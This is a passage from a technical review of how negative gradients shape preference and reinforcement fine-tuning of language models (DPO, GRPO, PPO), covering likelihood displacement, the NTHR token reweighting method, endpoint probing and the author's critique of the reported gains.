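That last result complicates the case for training on a model's own responses. The rejected responses came from the model itself, so they should have been likely enough to limit squeezing. But they did more harm than other models' text because they were so similar to the chosen responses. Continual sampling might have repaired the damage. Once the model began to comply, new pairs would have contained a compliant response and a refusal, a much clearer contrast. Razin and colleagues sampled only once, before training, so their experiment doesn't test this. They also don't claim that catastrophic displacement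 is common, since DPO often works well for general instruction following.

### Correct answers that gain little in GRPO

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for the same problem with fresh samples. The model wrote eight answers to each mathematics question, and they kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each remaining question, they made one GRPO update, measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers, and reset the model. They then repeated the test with the negative coefficients set to zero.

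On many questions, GRPO raised the likelihood of correct answers only slightly or lowered it, which Deng and colleagues call *lazy likelihood displacement*. Without the negative coefficients, the gains were often several times larger. The worst affected questions had wrong answers that were nearly right or that gave the right result in the wrong format. One wrong answer listed the primes below 30 correctly but then counted eight odd ones instead of nine. Penalising the whole answer also penalised the steps it shared with correct answers.

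This is puzzling given the zero-mean identity. If the model's success rate on a question is $p$, the identity makes the average gradient of wrong answers equal to $-p/(1-p)$ times that of correct ones. Small steps that lower the probability of freshly sampled wrong answers should then, on average, make correct answers more likely, so the measured harm must depend on something else. Eight samples give a noisy gradient, and Deng and colleagues scored the same correct answers that they had just trained on. If the optimiser also rescales each step, as common ones do, adding negative terms leaves less of the step for raising the probability of those particular answers. In one of the three models, the negative coefficients did increase the gains on some questions.

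Their remedy, NTHR (negative token hidden reward), scores each token in a wrong answer by how much lowering its probability would also lower the probability of the correct answers. It then reduces the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold. High-scoring tokens in the primes example included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". In the single-update test, removing the penalty on these tokens increased the probability gains of correct answers on every question, and by more than removing it from the same number of random tokens. Ren describes a similar score for finding harmful tokens before an update.

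Deng and colleagues then trained models fully and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | Positive-only (%) | NTHR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | – | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | – | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 39.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | – | 36.3 |

NTHR's advantage is consistent but is based on few problems. On the 3B model, its whole gain over GRPO comes from five extra correct answers on AMC, a 40-problem test.

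Positive-only training, which removes every negative coefficient, often raised the probability of correct answers much more in a single update, but final accuracy was 1.3 points lower than with GRPO. A larger rise in the probability of known correct answers therefore doesn't mean better training. Positive-only training still achieved 94% of GRPO's improvement, close to what Xiong and colleagues found with RAFT++.

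*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that call tools such as search engines. Its theorem implies that wrong responses do more damage when they resemble correct ones or have a low probability under the model. On-policy sampling makes low-probability wrong responses less common.

### Scoring the two halves of the gradient

Probability curves record the joint effect of everything in the loss. To separate the parts, Wang and colleagues developed *endpoint probing*, the method behind their DPO results described earlier. The *endpoints* are the fully trained model's responses to held-out prompts, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is their average negative log-probability. At each saved checkpoint, the score of a loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

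$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

If $\delta$ is positive, a small gradient step on $\mathcal{L}$ makes the final responses more likely. Because gradients add, the scores of the positive and negative halves sum to the score of the whole loss. For example, halves that score +5 and −6 give a total of −1. When Wang and colleagues took actual gradient steps from the checkpoints, the change in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ matched the score almost perfectly.

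The table gives the direction of each half relative to the final responses. For DPO, "familiar" prompts come from the same dataset as the training prompts, and "new" ones come from a different dataset about similar tasks:

| Method | Positive half | Negative half | Whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with negatives only | – | Towards | Towards |
| DPO, familiar prompts | Towards | No clear pull | Towards |
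| DPO, new prompts | Towards, later away | Away, later towards | Towards |
| Online DPO, new prompts | Towards, later away | Away, later towards | Weakly towards |
| PPO | Towards | Away | Slightly away |
| GRPO | Towards | Away | Varies |
| On-policy distillation | Towards, later away | Towards | Mostly towards |

The unlearning runs trained Llama models to stop giving certain answers. The loss had no other term, so the negative gradient alone must have determined what the models answered instead. The gradient's alignment with the final responses weakened towards the end of training.

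In offline DPO, the chosen and rejected halves switched roles on new prompts in both Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the late contribution of the rejected responses could help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, though they didn't measure generalisation and alignment together.

Online DPO showed the same switch as offline DPO at about the same point in training. Fresh sampling therefore doesn't determine what the negative half does, and Wang and colleagues think the loss and the kind of supervision matter more. This evidence comes from one run. They computed the gradients at every checkpoint from the same 500 pairs, collected over the whole run, so most of the pairs used at any checkpoint came from earlier or later versions of the policy, and the probe was not strictly on-policy.

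The positive and negative halves of the update opposed each other at every checkpoint in both PPO and GRPO. The GRPO tests covered function calling, customer service and mathematics, with a different model for each. In PPO the two halves nearly cancelled, leaving an update almost at right angles to the direction of the final responses. Wang and colleagues infer that the negative half sustains exploration by keeping the policy from settling too early on the responses that currently score well.

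### Removing and rescaling the halves

A negative score for one half of the DPO loss doesn't show that the half is harmful. Wang and colleagues removed the rejected half early in training, and in another test they removed the chosen half late, after its score on new prompts had turned negative. Removing the chosen half also lowered the win rate on both models, and they conclude that whichever half isn't leading restrains the other.

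The tests only weakly support that reading. Wang and colleagues never removed a half while its score was positive, so the score may be unrelated to the damage. They also left the other half at its usual strength, which changed the size of the updates.

Their improved version of DPO, which gradually shifts the weight from the chosen half to the rejected half, uses the loss

$$2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^{+} + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{-}$$

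where $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. On Qwen, the selected schedule left out the rejected half entirely for the first 100 steps and had shifted all the weight to it by step 200. It still did better than ordinary DPO, which had a win rate of 72.1% over the SFT model, and other schedules of the same kind reached 83.6–87.9%. On Llama 3 8B they reached 69.5–77.5%, compared with 67.1%. These win rates have no correction for length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain.

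For PPO and GRPO, Wang and colleagues multiplied only the negative half by a factor that could vary during training. The best version beat the standard method in every setting, but the selected factors have little in common:

| Setting | Change to the negative half |
|---|---|
| PPO, Llama 3 8B | Periodically weaker, by up to 99% |
| PPO, Pythia 2.8B | Periodically weaker, by up to 8% |
| PPO, Qwen3-1.7B | Periodically weaker, by up to 1% |
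| GRPO, function calling | Periodically weaker, by up to 0.1% |
| GRPO, customer service | Stronger by up to 80% as more groups of attempts succeed |
| GRPO, mathematics | Weaker by 10% throughout |

I don't see how weakening the negative half by at most 0.1% could produce a real improvement. Trying several schedules and keeping the one that does best on validation data would produce small gains by chance, even with three runs per setting. The DPO gains are large enough to take more seriously.

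### Target, restraint or exploration

The evidence that a negative gradient can determine a target is strongest when the loss contains nothing else. It is weaker in DPO, where the target is just the finished model's output, which depends on every update in the run. The rejected half may have aligned late because it was moving the model in a useful direction, or because the run ended during a phase when that half happened to dominate.

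The exploration reading fits Zhu and colleagues' entropy measurements, but the probing scores support it less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how varied the policy's samples were. In three of the five PPO and GRPO settings, they also favoured likely tokens when sampling training responses, by lowering the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens. That alone could produce the opposing scores. If responses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces them with probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Raising the probability of each sampled response then raises A's logit by 0.18 on average, and lowering it does the reverse. The endpoints were the final model's most likely responses, so a positive half would tend to point towards them and a negative half away from them even if the rewards were random. Repeating the probe with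 shuffled rewards would show how much of the pattern depends on which responses were good.

The PPO scores also do not explain the training. The final responses presumably became more likely over the run, yet the measured update pointed slightly away from them throughout. The probe uses the plain gradient of the clipped loss, without the KL penalty or the optimiser's momentum and rescaling, so the actual training steps may have pointed in a different direction.

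Even a perfect score would apply only to the run that produced it. Removing the negative half changes the policy, which changes the responses it samples and the updates that follow, so the new run could end with different responses. Measuring the value of the negative half therefore requires a full training run without it, with updates of matched size.
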